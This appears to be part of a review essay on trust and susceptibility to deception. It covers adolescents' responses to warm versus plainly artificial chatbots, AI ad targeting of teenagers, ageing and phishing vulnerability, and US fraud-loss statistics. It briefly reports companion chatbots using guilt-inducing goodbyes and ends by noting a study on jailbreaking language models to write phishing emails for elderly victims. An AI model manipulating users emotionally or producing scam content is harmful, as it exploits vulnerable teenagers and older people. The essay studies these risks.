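Older children also consider the subject when deciding whom to ask. In Murugavel and Girouard's *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, 125 children aged 7 to 14 chose whom they would ask about their own health. They chose a doctor over a chatbot 98% of the time, but chose an ordinary grown-up over a chatbot only 60% of the time.

Ozturk and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Hoehl, Krenn and Vincze, which found that older children are less inclined to treat machines as human but more likely to trust the information they provide. A teenager who knows that a chatbot has no feelings may think it is objective for that reason.

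Many psychologists think that the appeal of immediate rewards grows in early adolescence, before self-control has caught up. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, describe young adolescents as highly sensitive to their peers' opinions of them and to difficulties with friends and family. Better reasoning about sources helps teenagers judge whether a claim is true, but it offers little protection here because a chatbot that offers sympathy or company may make no claim they could check.

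### Warm chatbots and plainly artificial ones

Kim and colleagues tested how much a chatbot's manner matters. They asked 284 American adolescents aged 11 to 15, and one parent of each, to read two short conversations in which a pupil complained to a chatbot that classmates had ignored their ideas for a group project. In one, the chatbot was warm and said "I care" and "I've got your back no matter what happens". In the other, it was polite but said that AI doesn't experience feelings, and described what many students find helpful. Both chatbots encouraged the pupil to talk to the group.

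Among adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the warm chatbot and 14% the plain one. They also rated the two chatbots on scales from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Warm chatbot | Plainly artificial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeability | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

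The clearest effect was on closeness. The effect on trust was smaller, and Kim and colleagues don't list it among those that remained after they controlled for AI use and mental health diagnoses. They describe the two chatbots as similarly helpful because the difference in helpfulness was not statistically significant. But that difference was larger than the one in trust, so the experiment doesn't establish that a chatbot would seem just as helpful without the warmth.

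The study also can't show which part of the warm style made the difference, because the plain chatbot was both cooler in tone and reminded the reader that it was an AI. A third version, friendly but open about having no feelings, would have separated the two. The adolescents also only read about someone else's conversation, which may feel quite different from receiving sympathy about their own problem.

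Those who preferred the warm chatbot had poorer family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more anxiety than those who preferred the plain one. Kim and colleagues call them socially and emotionally vulnerable, which is a little strong for the group as a whole. Their anxiety averaged 51.3 on a scale where the average young person scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10, so they were about as anxious as their peers. Those who preferred the plain chatbot averaged 44.9, which is calmer than average. Preference was also only weakly related to family relationships, accounting for about 5% of the variation, so it is a poor way to identify troubled teenagers.

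### A companion or a tool for schoolwork

How often teenagers meet this kind of warmth depends on what they use chatbots for, and surveys of that use seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues cite one in which about three quarters of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion, and a third used one for social relationships. Yet Kopp (2026), in *The Persuasion Pipeline*, reports that only 64% of American teenagers have used any AI chatbot, and that 30% use one daily. Companions are a type of chatbot, so the surveys must differ in whom they asked or what they counted. The higher figure depends on a broad definition of "companion", which includes ChatGPT when a teenager uses it to talk about their day.

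Adults use AI companions too. In Kim and colleagues' sample, 58% of the adolescents and 52% of the parents had tried a dedicated companion app such as Character.AI or Replika. Kim and colleagues recruited all of them through an online research platform, so both figures may be higher than in the general population.

Pupils in Shanghai described much more practical uses of chatbots. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on questionnaires from 152 pupils, aged 16 on average, and interviews with 15 of them. The interviewees mostly used chatbots to fix code, complete assignments and collect material for essays, and much less often for emotional conversations. One pupil thought chatbots were too compliant for such conversations, because conflict is an important part of emotional experience. Another thought it sounded too human to say that a chatbot "tries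 its best". Most said that parents and teachers encouraged them to use AI for learning, and some had strict limits on device time.

Keeping an emotional distance didn't make them sceptical about the answers. One said that if they had chosen B on a question they were unsure about and the chatbot answered D, they would "definitely believe it". Fourteen of the 15 had received poor answers, including references that didn't exist, but most carried on using the chatbots.

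Trust among these teenagers appears moderate from their questionnaires, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as relatively high. The average score on the 12-question trust scale was 36, the midpoint of the possible range of 12 to 60. The interviewees were volunteers with a lot of experience of chatbots, and they may well trust chatbots more than their classmates do.

Among Shanghai pupils older than about 16 and a half, those with more social anxiety trusted chatbots less, whereas the American adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot were more anxious than the others. The Americans were younger, though, and they were choosing a style of conversation, while the Shanghai pupils were mostly judging a study aid. Qiu and colleagues found the age pattern only after their original prediction about social anxiety had failed, so it needs replication.

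Culture, age, school rules and the way each team recruited participants may all explain some of the contrast between the two countries. Whatever the reason for the contrast, what teenagers use chatbots for affects how they might be misled. Those who use them only for homework may get false answers, but will seldom encounter the guilt-inducing goodbyes that some companion apps use.

### Selling to teenagers

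Advertising, a third kind of exposure, can reach both groups. Teenagers already face commercial pressure in apps such as DramaBox. Kopp argues that AI is now changing how companies find and talk to young customers. She works for the Center for Digital Democracy, an American group that campaigns on privacy and children's marketing, and she wrote her report partly to argue for new rules.

It classes seven of the nine companies it names (Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap and xAI) as "confirmed or likely" to show adverts inside AI chats, use chats to target adverts elsewhere, or both. That count includes both confirmed and likely practices. It covers the companies' business in general and doesn't show how many teenagers have seen such an advert.

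Companies openly sell some of the tools Kopp describes, so those claims are easy to check. With Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max, an advertiser sets a goal, such as downloads of a game, and software shows the advert to a range of people, records who responds and finds more people like them. If the people who respond are mostly 14, the advert will increasingly reach 14-year-olds, even though nobody chose an age group and the system may have no data on anyone's age. Kopp also lists tools that let people buy things without leaving a conversation, including OpenAI's Instant Checkout.

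Her stronger claims are interpretations. She describes choosing which advert to show each person as assessing that person's susceptibility, whatever the company calls it. This reasonably describes software that predicts who will respond, but a response isn't always a sign of weakness, since a teenager may click on an advert for football boots because they need a pair.

She also argues that young people are unlikely to recognise an advert when it comes from a chatbot they trust. This is plausible, particularly if the chatbot is warm and the recommendation looks like advice. But Kim and colleagues' chatbots weren't selling anything, so their experiment didn't test whether feeling closer to a chatbot leads to more purchases. Another experiment could test this by having both kinds of chatbot recommend the same product, with and without a label marking the recommendation as paid for by a company.

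### Whether teenagers are easier to persuade than adults

People who worry about teenagers and AI often take it for granted that teenagers are easier to persuade than adults. Kopp's argument relies partly on the idea that their ability to recognise advertising is still developing. Qiu and colleagues begin from the view that the changes of adolescence may make teenagers particularly likely to trust AI, but they had no adults to compare them with. Of the seven studies of young people's responses to machines, three included adults:

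| Study | Ages of the young people | Adults | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vollmer and colleagues | 7 to 9 | Yes, in a separate experiment | Agreement with robots that were obviously wrong |
| Flanagan and colleagues | 4 to 7 | Yes, playing the same game | Willingness to follow a partner's suggestion |
| Kim and colleagues | 11 to 15 | Yes, the adolescents' parents | Preferred style of chatbot |
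| Ozturk and colleagues | 8 to 18 | No | Design choices and reasons for trust |
| Qiu and colleagues | About 16 on average | No | Stated trust |
| Vahedian Movahed and Martin | About 7, and 12 to 14 | No | Questions to a chatbot and stated trust |
| Murugavel and Girouard | 7 to 14 | No | Choice of whom to ask about health |

The two experiments that measured whether people followed a machine's wrong answers involved children under ten, and their results conflict. Only Kim and colleagues compared teenagers with adults, and they compared only preferences. A larger share of parents than adolescents chose the plain chatbot (29% against 14%), but 53% of parents still preferred the warm one. Kim and colleagues say in one place that parents chose for their child and in another that they chose for themselves. If they were choosing for their child, their answers reflect caution about children's use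 of AI and are little evidence of what would sway the parents themselves.

Older adolescents trusted the warm chatbot slightly less than younger ones did, but age accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. The age range was too narrow to rule out a larger difference between a 13-year-old and a 40-year-old. Kim and colleagues may already have some of the data needed to look for one, because the parents also rated both chatbots for trust and emotional closeness. The published analysis uses only the adolescents' ratings.

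## How judging honesty changes in later life

Studies that compare teenagers with adults usually treat adults as a single group, but judgement can also change between the ages of 30 and 80. Researchers have proposed several reasons why older adults might judge honesty less well: slower thinking and weaker working memory, a muted response to warning signs, a preference for positive information, loneliness, and poor awareness of their own mistakes. The evidence is much better for some of these explanations than for others. Any explanation must also account for studies in which older adults judge news headlines at least as well as younger adults do.

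### Working memory and phishing emails

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Someone reading an email that seems to come from their bank has to remember the sender's odd address while reading the request, and compare both with how the bank normally behaves. In their research review *Financial Fraud and Deception in Aging*, Ebner, Pehlivanoglu and Shoenfelt (2023) report that intuitive decision-making is fairly well preserved with age, while this kind of systematic checking becomes less efficient.

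Pehlivanoglu, Shoenfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype*, measured vulnerability to phishing by recording what people did with emails instead of asking how careful they were. They recruited 182 adults in Florida aged 18 to 90, telling them only that the study was about how well people understand themselves and others. Over 30 days they sent each person 60 simulated phishing emails. Participants scored one point each for ever opening an email, clicking on a link, and typing information into the linked page, for a total of 0 to 3. The researchers revealed the deception afterwards, and every participant agreed to let them use the data.

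The participants also rated 40 emails in the laboratory, half phishing and half safe, which measured how well they could tell the two apart. They took tests of memory, speed and reasoning, and gave a blood sample that the researchers checked for APOE e4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. A quarter of the participants carried the variant. Everyone over 55 had passed a screening test for normal cognition.

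Older participants did worse on both phishing tests. The results imply that with a 50-year increase in age, d' (the measure of discernment) falls by about 0.4 and the odds of a higher (worse) score on the real-life test rise almost fourfold. The risk was greatest for older people who carried APOE e4 and had weak working memory (measured by repeating strings of digits backwards). Among people without the variant, working memory made no detectable difference to the effect of age. Processing speed didn't predict performance, so the study offers little support for the idea that older people did worse because they think more slowly.

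The finding about this combination is fragile. Only 46 participants of any age carried the variant, so few can have been older carriers with weak working memory. The combined effect was only narrowly statistically significant in each test (p = 0.036 and p = 0.042), and the researchers had tried several measures of cognition, any of which could have produced a result by chance. The pattern's appearance in both tests is only somewhat reassuring, because the same people took both.

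The real-life score also combines poor discernment with a habit of opening every email. Someone who does this but never clicks on a link scores one point, although opening an email is fairly harmless. Laboratory and real-life scores had a correlation of −0.21, so discernment in the laboratory accounted for only about 4% of the variation in real-life scores.

Evidence from actual victims is harder to interpret. *The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 151 Canadians aged 60 and over, 51 of whom had been defrauded since turning 50. Victims rated their own language, memory and attention 0.65 standard deviations lower than non-victims did. However, they gave these ratings after the fraud, which could easily have lowered their opinion of their own minds. The paper also states that a ten-point drop in the cognitive score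 made someone about 11 times more likely to be a victim, but its odds ratio of 0.93 per point implies that the odds only double.

### Faces and other warning signs

In *Neural and behavioral bases of age differences in perceptions of trust* (2012), the psychologists Elizabeth Castle, Shelley Taylor and colleagues proposed that older adults lack a gut feeling that something is wrong. They showed 30 photographs of faces to 119 adults aged 55 to 84 and to 24 younger adults with an average age of 23. The two groups gave similar ratings to faces the researchers had chosen as trustworthy or neutral, but the older group rated the untrustworthy faces as more trustworthy and approachable than the younger group did.

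The researchers then scanned the brains of 23 older and 21 younger adults while they looked at the faces. In the younger adults, untrustworthy faces produced a strong response in the anterior insula, a region that helps people sense the state of their own body. The response in the older adults was much weaker.

These results show an age difference in reactions to faces, but a face is poor evidence of honesty. A professional fraudster may look trustworthy, in which case a strong reaction to untrustworthy faces wouldn't help. According to UCLA Health's *Why older adults become fraud victims more often*, Taylor's father lost $6,000 to a stranger he called "such a nice man". Taylor also suggests that financial judgement may start to deteriorate in the early to mid-fifties, but ratings of photographs can't establish this.

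A better test would give people real evidence about someone's conduct and measure whether they use it. Van Geen, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Age-related differences in trust decisions*, did this with 45 younger adults and 41 cognitively normal older adults, whose average age was 73. Participants saw 32 faces and learned whether each person had shared $10 equally with them or kept all of it. They then chose whether to play again with that person or with someone picked at random. How generous a face looked was unrelated to whether the person had shared the money.

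The younger adults made the better choice slightly more often than chance, while the older adults did not. The older adults could recognise the faces but couldn't reliably remember who had shared the money. When someone had kept the money, the older adults were more likely than the younger adults to choose that person, and a generous-looking face influenced them more. They even chose some people whom they later remembered as having kept the money.

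Across all the faces, however, looks swayed both age groups about equally. Van Geen and colleagues conclude that younger adults have the same biases but are better at overriding them. An experiment in *FACING TRUSTWORTHINESS* (Horta, Shoenfelt and colleagues, 2023) points the same way. In it, 143 younger and 129 older adults played a gambling game with decks of cards, and for some of them faces represented the decks. Ebner and colleagues report that when trustworthy-looking faces represented losing decks, older adults had more difficulty abandoning their first impression.

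This weakness should matter most when a fraudster comes back or a charming acquaintance has already broken a promise. It matters less for a single email from a stranger, where there is no past conduct to remember. The task was harder than remembering people's conduct in ordinary life, since participants saw each of the 32 strangers' decisions only once, for a few seconds.

### A preference for positive information

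Many psychologists think that people pay more attention to positive information as they age, and the mistakes in van Geen and colleagues' memory test fit this idea. Older adults misremembered selfish people as generous more often than the reverse, with a response bias of −0.22 (negative values mean a tendency to remember people as generous). Younger adults showed no reliable bias. The preference for positive information may work mainly when people can't remember what someone did and have to guess, as these older adults tended to guess that the person had been generous.

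Ebner and colleagues also cite work linking a more positive mood to poorer detection of fake news at older ages. But a cheerful person doesn't necessarily prefer good news, so this is a different claim. And a generally positive outlook can't explain why older adults are more inclined than younger ones to call headlines false.

### Loneliness

Little evidence supports the popular explanation that loneliness makes older people easier to deceive. Ebner and colleagues state that loneliness increases the risk of deception, particularly in older adults. But in Judges and colleagues' survey, 49% of victims and 52% of non-victims lived alone. Living alone isn't the same as being lonely, but Ueno, Daiku and colleagues gave 101 older adults in Japan a standard loneliness questionnaire and also found no link with scam vulnerability (*Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, 2021).

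Earlier studies of victims seem to disagree about the role of social life. In one, older victims of telephone fraud tended to be divorced or separated, which was associated with loneliness. In another, people who took part in more community activities were more likely to be victims. Both findings could be true if social life mainly affects exposure. A lonely person may stay on the line with a friendly caller, and a sociable person may meet more people who are trying to sell something.

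### Awareness of one's own mistakes

Overconfidence could be dangerous even when discernment is only a little impaired, because people who know they are bad at spotting fraud can ask someone else to check an offer. Ueno and colleagues cite a study by Gamble and colleagues in which older fraud victims showed cognitive decline and were overconfident about their financial knowledge. This doesn't show that people generally become less aware of their mistakes with age. In *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, people in all demographic groups had a good sense of how well they could tell true news from false.

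Noticing a decline in their own memory or thinking may not be enough to protect people from exploitation. In *Practical judgment in aging*, 33 older adults felt that their memory or thinking was getting worse, although tests found no impairment (subjective cognitive decline). They scored higher than 30 adults without such concerns on one scale of vulnerability to financial exploitation, but the groups did not differ on a second scale.

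### When better cognition went with higher vulnerability

Contrary to most of this research, Ueno and colleagues' main finding was that among people with cognitive decline, those with better general cognition described themselves as more vulnerable. The study had 101 participants, 50 with cognitive decline ranging from mild impairment to mild dementia and 51 with none. All of them rated how well six statements described them, including "I am interested in tempting offers". In the group with decline, cognition that was one standard deviation higher went with self-rated vulnerability that was 0.46 standard deviations higher. In the group without decline, cognition had no detectable link with vulnerability.

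The paper's title calls mild cognitive decline a risk factor, but the two groups' average scores, 4.9 and 4.6 out of 18, did not differ reliably. Ueno and colleagues suggest that vulnerability rises with mild decline and then falls, because a person with more severe decline may not understand the offer well enough to fall for it. This is possible, since someone who can't follow a long explanation of an investment may never send money. A rise and fall would also fit an earlier study by Han and colleagues, which covered mild impairment but not dementia and found that worse cognition went with higher vulnerability.

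Alternatively, people with more severe decline may have described themselves less accurately. They may not notice when they give in to pressure, or may forget it afterward. If so, the questionnaire would make them look less vulnerable than they are. Sending practice phishing emails to people with different degrees of decline, with consent from them and their families, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

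The results could also be due to chance, because the researchers let a computer choose among 20 possible predictors for a group of only 50 people. Their original nine statements didn't measure a single trait consistently, so they dropped three. Two of those, about picking up the phone immediately and refusing to listen to strangers, were perhaps the closest to actual behaviour.

The paper also has an inconsistency that affects its main result. Ueno and colleagues code women as 1 and men as 2, and report a negative coefficient for sex. That should mean that men scored lower on vulnerability, yet they conclude that men were more vulnerable. They may have described the codes incorrectly. But if the vulnerability scores were reversed instead, the finding about cognition would reverse too, and would agree with most other studies. It is too early to conclude that dementia protects people from scams.

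### Susceptibility as an early sign of dementia

A long-running study at Rush University in Chicago suggests that susceptibility to scams can appear years before dementia. *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease*, by Boyle, Wang and colleagues, reports on 1,092 people who were free of dementia at the start and averaged 81 years old. Participants first rated five statements, including some about whether they answered calls from unknown numbers and listened to telemarketers. Clinicians then examined them every year for an average of five years and diagnosed Alzheimer's dementia in 188.

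Each additional point on the seven-point susceptibility scale was associated with onset at an age about 3.9% younger. The estimated average age of onset was 90.9 for people near the top of the range of scores and 98.2 for those near the bottom. The gap was similar among the 770 people who had shown no cognitive impairment at the start (93.6 compared with 100.2).

The direction of this result is more trustworthy than the exact ages. About 83% of participants didn't develop Alzheimer's dementia during the study, and those who did were 89.5 on average when diagnosed. The estimates of 98 and 100 therefore depend heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted. But the association remained after they adjusted for cognition, sex and education, and it agrees with earlier work on the same project. HealthDay News (2019) reported that low awareness of scams went with a higher risk of Alzheimer's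 dementia among 935 people, 16.1% of whom developed it in about six years.

Boyle and colleagues think that Alzheimer's disease affects judgement before it shows up in ordinary memory tests, which would make susceptibility to scams an early symptom. Listening to telemarketers is very unlikely to cause the disease. In Rush University's account of the 2019 study, Boyle calls low scam awareness possibly "a very early sign". The team had also found more amyloid beta, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease, in the brains of more susceptible people.

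This is the most plausible explanation, but the analysis measured each person's susceptibility only once, at the start, so it can't show whether someone had recently become easier to mislead or had always been that way. A lifelong trait that goes with a higher risk of dementia for some other reason would produce the same pattern. The case that susceptibility is an early sign of dementia would be much stronger if it rose in the years before diagnosis.

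The questionnaire also partly measures exposure, since a person who answers every call will hear from more fraudsters. People with higher scores were more likely to engage with the caller in an experiment that imitated a government impostor scam, but Boyle and colleagues accept that the questionnaire may not be the best tool for predicting impairment in an individual.

If they are right about early disease, part of the average difference between younger and older adults comes from a minority whose brains are already changing, rather than from ageing in everyone. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found extra risk among APOE e4 carriers and greater variation in phishing detection at older ages, and both findings would fit this explanation. Even among Boyle and colleagues' participants, aged 58 to 100, age accounted for only about 10% of the variation in susceptibility.

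### Experience and false news

Older people have also had more time to learn how dishonest offers work. *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (Shang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 21 studies and found no consensus on how cognitive decline affects susceptibility, although more than 60% of the studies of susceptibility attributed it to cognitive decline. The review discusses Ross and colleagues' argument that experience is more useful against fraud than raw cognitive ability. Ross and colleagues also point out that laboratory tests can underestimate older people. For example, older adults are worse than younger adults at remembering to carry out an intended task in the laboratory, but better at it in everyday life.

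False news is a good test of whether knowledge compensates for cognitive decline. *The role of analytical reasoning and source credibility* cites a 2020 review by Nadia Brashier and Daniel Schacter, which argued that this decline only partly explains older adults' susceptibility to fake news. Growing trust in other people and less experience with online media may also contribute. *One Dose Is Not Enough* cites a study in which Americans over 65 were seven times more likely to share political fake news than those aged 18 to 29. It also describes evidence that age was only weakly linked to belief in Covid-19 misinformation in four of five countries.

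People can share an article without having judged it to be true, but when researchers ask directly about accuracy, older adults do well, as in the experiments that Sultan and colleagues pooled. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* cites comparisons suggesting that online and offline samples may differ very little, so the worry that older online volunteers are unrepresentative may be overstated.

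*Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* tested a specific prediction of the memory account. Repetition makes false claims seem truer, and this effect should be stronger in people who forget where they heard a claim. In two experiments, younger and older adults gave these average accuracy ratings:

| Group | Real, seen once | False, seen once | False, seen three times |
|---|---|---|---|
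| Younger adults, experiment 1 | 3.81 | 3.54 | 3.72 |
| Older adults, experiment 1 | 3.47 | 3.11 | 3.23 |
| Younger adults, experiment 2 | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.51 |
| Older adults, experiment 2 | 3.50 | 3.23 | 3.31 |

Repeating false headlines raised their accuracy ratings by 0.12 to 0.18 points among younger adults and by 0.08 to 0.12 among older adults, so older adults were not more affected. Both groups also rated real headlines above false ones by about the same margin. The clearest difference was in response bias, with younger adults rating every kind of headline as more accurate than older adults did.

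The oldest people, however, may be worse at detecting deception. In *Fake News Detection in Aging During the Era of Infodemic*, Pehlivanoglu, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that younger and older adults were similarly good at spotting fake news overall, and that both were worse at it when the news was about Covid-19 than when it was about other subjects. Ebner and colleagues report that within the older group, aged 61 to 87, detection fell with greater age as analytical reasoning declined.

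### Sceptical of headlines, trusting of people

Older adults can be good at judging headlines and still be easier to mislead in other ways, because discernment and response bias both vary with the task. Decades of following the news help people judge a headline, but they don't help anyone remember which of 32 strangers kept the money in van Geen and colleagues' memory test. Older adults leaned towards disbelief in the headline studies but towards thinking well of people in the memory test.

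Being poor at judging honesty is different from being too trusting. A trusting person who can tell honest people from dishonest ones may come to little harm. Judges et al. asked people how much they trusted family, neighbours, strangers and others, and found no reliable difference between older victims and non-victims.

Response bias could also explain some of the disagreement between phishing studies. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite a study by Sarno and colleagues in which older adults detected more phishing emails than younger ones, and Shang and colleagues cite the same team for the idea that older people compensate for cognitive decline by being more cautious. In an invented example, an older adult flags 80% of phishing emails and 40% of safe ones, while a younger adult flags 70% and 15%. The older adult catches more phishing emails by being more cautious, but is worse at telling them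 apart from safe ones, with a d' of 1.1 against the younger adult's 1.6.

Caution also takes time, and most headline tests let people answer at their own pace. A fraudster on the phone can demand a decision before the call ends. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* found that people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones when hurried, even though the experiment did not expose them to the charm or fear that a fraudster can also use.

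Age differences in susceptibility also depend on the kind of appeal. In a field study that Ebner and colleagues describe, older adults were most likely to fall for phishing emails that offered a favour and relied on the wish to return it. Younger adults were most likely to fall for emails about something that would soon run out. Which age group looks more susceptible in a test could therefore depend on its mix of favours and expiring offers.

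## Who loses money to scams, and what AI changes

Laboratory studies usually show every participant the same messages, but real fraudsters choose whom to contact and what to offer. Records of losses therefore reflect the fraudsters' choices as well as the victims' judgement. Two US agencies keep large sets of these records. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects complaints about internet crime, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, collects reports of fraud in general. Older people lose the most money in both sets, but the evidence that fraudsters cheat them more often is weak.

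### Complaints and losses by age

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts just over a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses. Nearly four in five complaints gave the person's age. The averages and percentages below follow from the FBI's counts:

| Age | Complaints | Losses | Average loss per complaint | Share about extortion | Share about tech support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 | 42% | 1% |
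| 20 to 29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 | 24% | 3% |
| 30 to 39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 | 10% | 3% |
| 40 to 49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 to 59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 | 6% | 4% |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 | 5% | 11% |

The oldest group filed the most complaints partly because it spans more than three decades of age, while most of the others span one. It filed about a quarter of the complaints that gave an age, roughly its share of the population, but suffered 46% of the losses.

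A small share of very large losses raises these averages. People aged 60 and over filed 469,597 fraud reports for 2025, according to the FTC's latest report, summarised in *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). About 123,000 of those filings included a loss, for a total of just over $3 billion, or about $24,000 each. The 6% of older victims who lost $100,000 or more accounted for 70% of the money, according to *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (Inland News Today, 2026). The other 94% lost about $8,000 on average.

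The median victim's loss is lower still, but it also rises with age. AARP reports FTC medians for 2024 of about $417 for people in their twenties and $1,000 for people in their seventies. For 2025, *Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025* reports a median of $305 for people in their twenties, and *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans* (Novak, 2026) reports $2,000 for people aged 80 and over.

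The FBI's total for older people is more than twice the FTC's. The US Government Accountability Office notes that federal agencies have no common definition of scams and no government-wide estimate of them. The FTC leaves FBI complaints out of its analysis by age because the two agencies use different age bands. Both totals are partial counts that overlap, so neither their sum nor either one alone gives the true figure.

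### Different scams at different ages

Extortion makes up 42% of complaints from people under 20, and much of it is sextortion, in which a criminal threatens to publish intimate images of the victim. The FBI received 11,316 sextortion reports from people under 20, with losses of $1.3 million, or about $115 per report. People aged 60 and over filed 6,121 such reports, with losses of about $2,400 per report. The teenagers' financial losses are small, but the FBI also describes victims whose shame and fear stop them from asking for help, and criminals who demand more images instead of money. A measure of harm that counts only money will therefore underestimate teenagers' vulnerability.

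Older people are especially likely to report tech support scams, in which scammers claim, by phone or pop-up message, that something is wrong with the victim's computer or account. People aged 60 and over filed 45% of the FBI's complaints about these scams and lost about half the money. In the FTC's data for 2025, according to Novak, older adults were more than four times as likely as younger ones to report losing money to tech support scams and 48% more likely to report losing money to romance scams. They were less likely to report losing money to online shopping scams.

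This last difference strongly affects the overall comparison, because people of every age report losing money to shopping fraud more often than to any other kind. Suppose 1,000 younger adults suffer 70 shopping frauds of $100 each and 30 larger frauds of $2,000 each, while 1,000 older adults, who shop online less, suffer 20 of the shopping frauds and 30 of the larger ones. The older group then has half as many victims and a median loss 20 times as high, although the larger frauds were equally common and costly in both groups. Shopping habits could explain some of the real gap between young and old, though it probably has other causes too.

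### Whether fraudsters cheat older people more often

The FTC (2025) counted 421,031 fraud reports from people aged 60 and over in 2024, of which 109,580 (26%) included a loss. For people in their twenties, the share was 44%, according to the bank Synovus, which also used FTC data for 2024. (Synovus's page describes this as 44% of everyone in their twenties, but the figure must refer to those who reported a fraud.) *Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* (Shimpi) charts the FTC's 2025 data for Illinois and shows the same pattern. Among people who reported a fraud, 41.5% of those aged 19 and under had lost money, compared with 16.0% of those aged 80 and over. The median loss was $129 in the younger group and $1,500 in the older group.

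These percentages don't establish that younger people are easier to fool, because they also depend on who reports failed scams. Novak notes that older people are generally more likely to report an attempted fraud that cost them nothing. In an invented example, fraudsters contact 10,000 younger and 10,000 older adults. In each group, 500 people lose money and 50 of them report it. Of the people who lost nothing, 1% of the younger group (95 people) and 2% of the older group (190) also report the attempt. Losses then appear in 34% of the younger group's reports and 21% of the older group's, although both groups were equally easy to fool.

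Someone who reports a scam without a loss may still have been fooled by it. Knowable Magazine's *When scammers target seniors* (2026) describes Jane Isay, a former book editor who was 81 when a pop-up message on her computer warned of a problem with her bank account. A man on the phone told her to withdraw $35,000 for safekeeping, and she went to two branches of her bank to get enough cash. The head teller at the second branch warned her in a note that it was a scam. Isay would count as someone who lost nothing, even though she had believed the scammer until the bank stepped in.

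Counting only the reports that include a loss avoids both problems, and the FTC found lower rates among older adults in 2024 by that measure too. But the comparison assumes that victims of every age are equally willing to report. The FTC cites a study in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, so even a small difference in willingness matters. If 6% of younger victims and 4% of older ones complained, the younger group would file 50% more reports of losses even if both groups had the same number of victims. The FTC estimates that fraud cost older Americans between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion in 2025. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how many large losses go unreported.

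The ranking of age groups can also change quickly, as it did in the consumer bureaus' scam tracker between 2024 and 2025.

Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone. AARP (2026) surveyed 1,696 American adults and found that 41% of those aged 50 and over said they had been fraud victims, against 35% of those aged 18 to 49. The higher figure doesn't by itself show that older people are more vulnerable, because they have had many more years in which to be defrauded. A 65-year-old has been an adult for 47 years and a 33-year-old for 15. If 35% of people became victims within 15 years and the risk stayed constant through life, about 74% would be victims after 47 years. The survey's 41% is far lower, which suggests that older people have faced a lower risk per year, unless many have forgotten old frauds or fraud was much rarer when they were young. Both are quite likely, so the survey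 is weak evidence about which age group is more vulnerable.

Knowable Magazine also reports an estimate that financial exploitation harms between 5% and 17% of people over 60. Exploitation is usually a broader category than scams and can include theft by relatives and carers. The estimate has no matching figure for younger adults.

Studies that compare age groups directly have found little evidence that fraudsters cheat older people more often. Yang and colleagues describe a study in which Nolte and colleagues showed younger, middle-aged and older adults offers typical of Covid-19 scams. Willingness to respond didn't differ by age, and older adults judged the offers riskier and less beneficial than younger groups did. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2014 review by Ross and colleagues, which found no compelling evidence that consumer fraud disproportionately affects older people. On current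 evidence, older Americans probably lose money to fraud no more often than younger adults overall, but they lose it considerably more often to tech support scams.

### Why older people lose more each time

The simplest explanation is that older people have more to lose. According to Novak, baby boomers, who are now between 62 and 80, hold about 51% of American wealth, while millennials hold 11%. Novak finds it notable that people over 80 report the largest losses even though they also hold only about 11%, but there are far fewer of them than millennials, so that share is much more money per person. Dollar losses are also an imperfect measure of harm, because losing $305 can hurt a student with no savings more than losing $2,000 hurts a comfortable pensioner.

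Wealth also attracts fraudsters. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting operations and five victims. In these scams, the fraudster builds a friendship or romance by text message over weeks or months, then persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment. Most of the interviewees were low-level workers, and most of those were victims of human trafficking. They described collecting a target's age, job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations so the team could decide whether to continue. The operators looked for people who had money and people who were lonely or wanted company.

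If many fraudsters select targets this way, older people with savings will face more of the costly scams even if they are no easier to persuade. Loss records can't distinguish this effect from poor judgement because they don't include how many people of each age the fraudsters contacted or dropped.

### What AI makes cheaper

Before LLMs, most of the work in an email scam was writing a different, plausible message for each person, in good English or Japanese, and answering the replies. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, argue that LLMs remove most of this work. A fraudster can now produce thousands of distinct emails, which are harder for filters to catch by matching them to a known message. Fluent translation also lets fraudsters work in languages they don't speak, and readers who relied on clumsy grammar as a warning lose that clue. In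 signal detection terms, false messages now seem more truthful, so discernment falls for everyone who used the clue, whatever their age.

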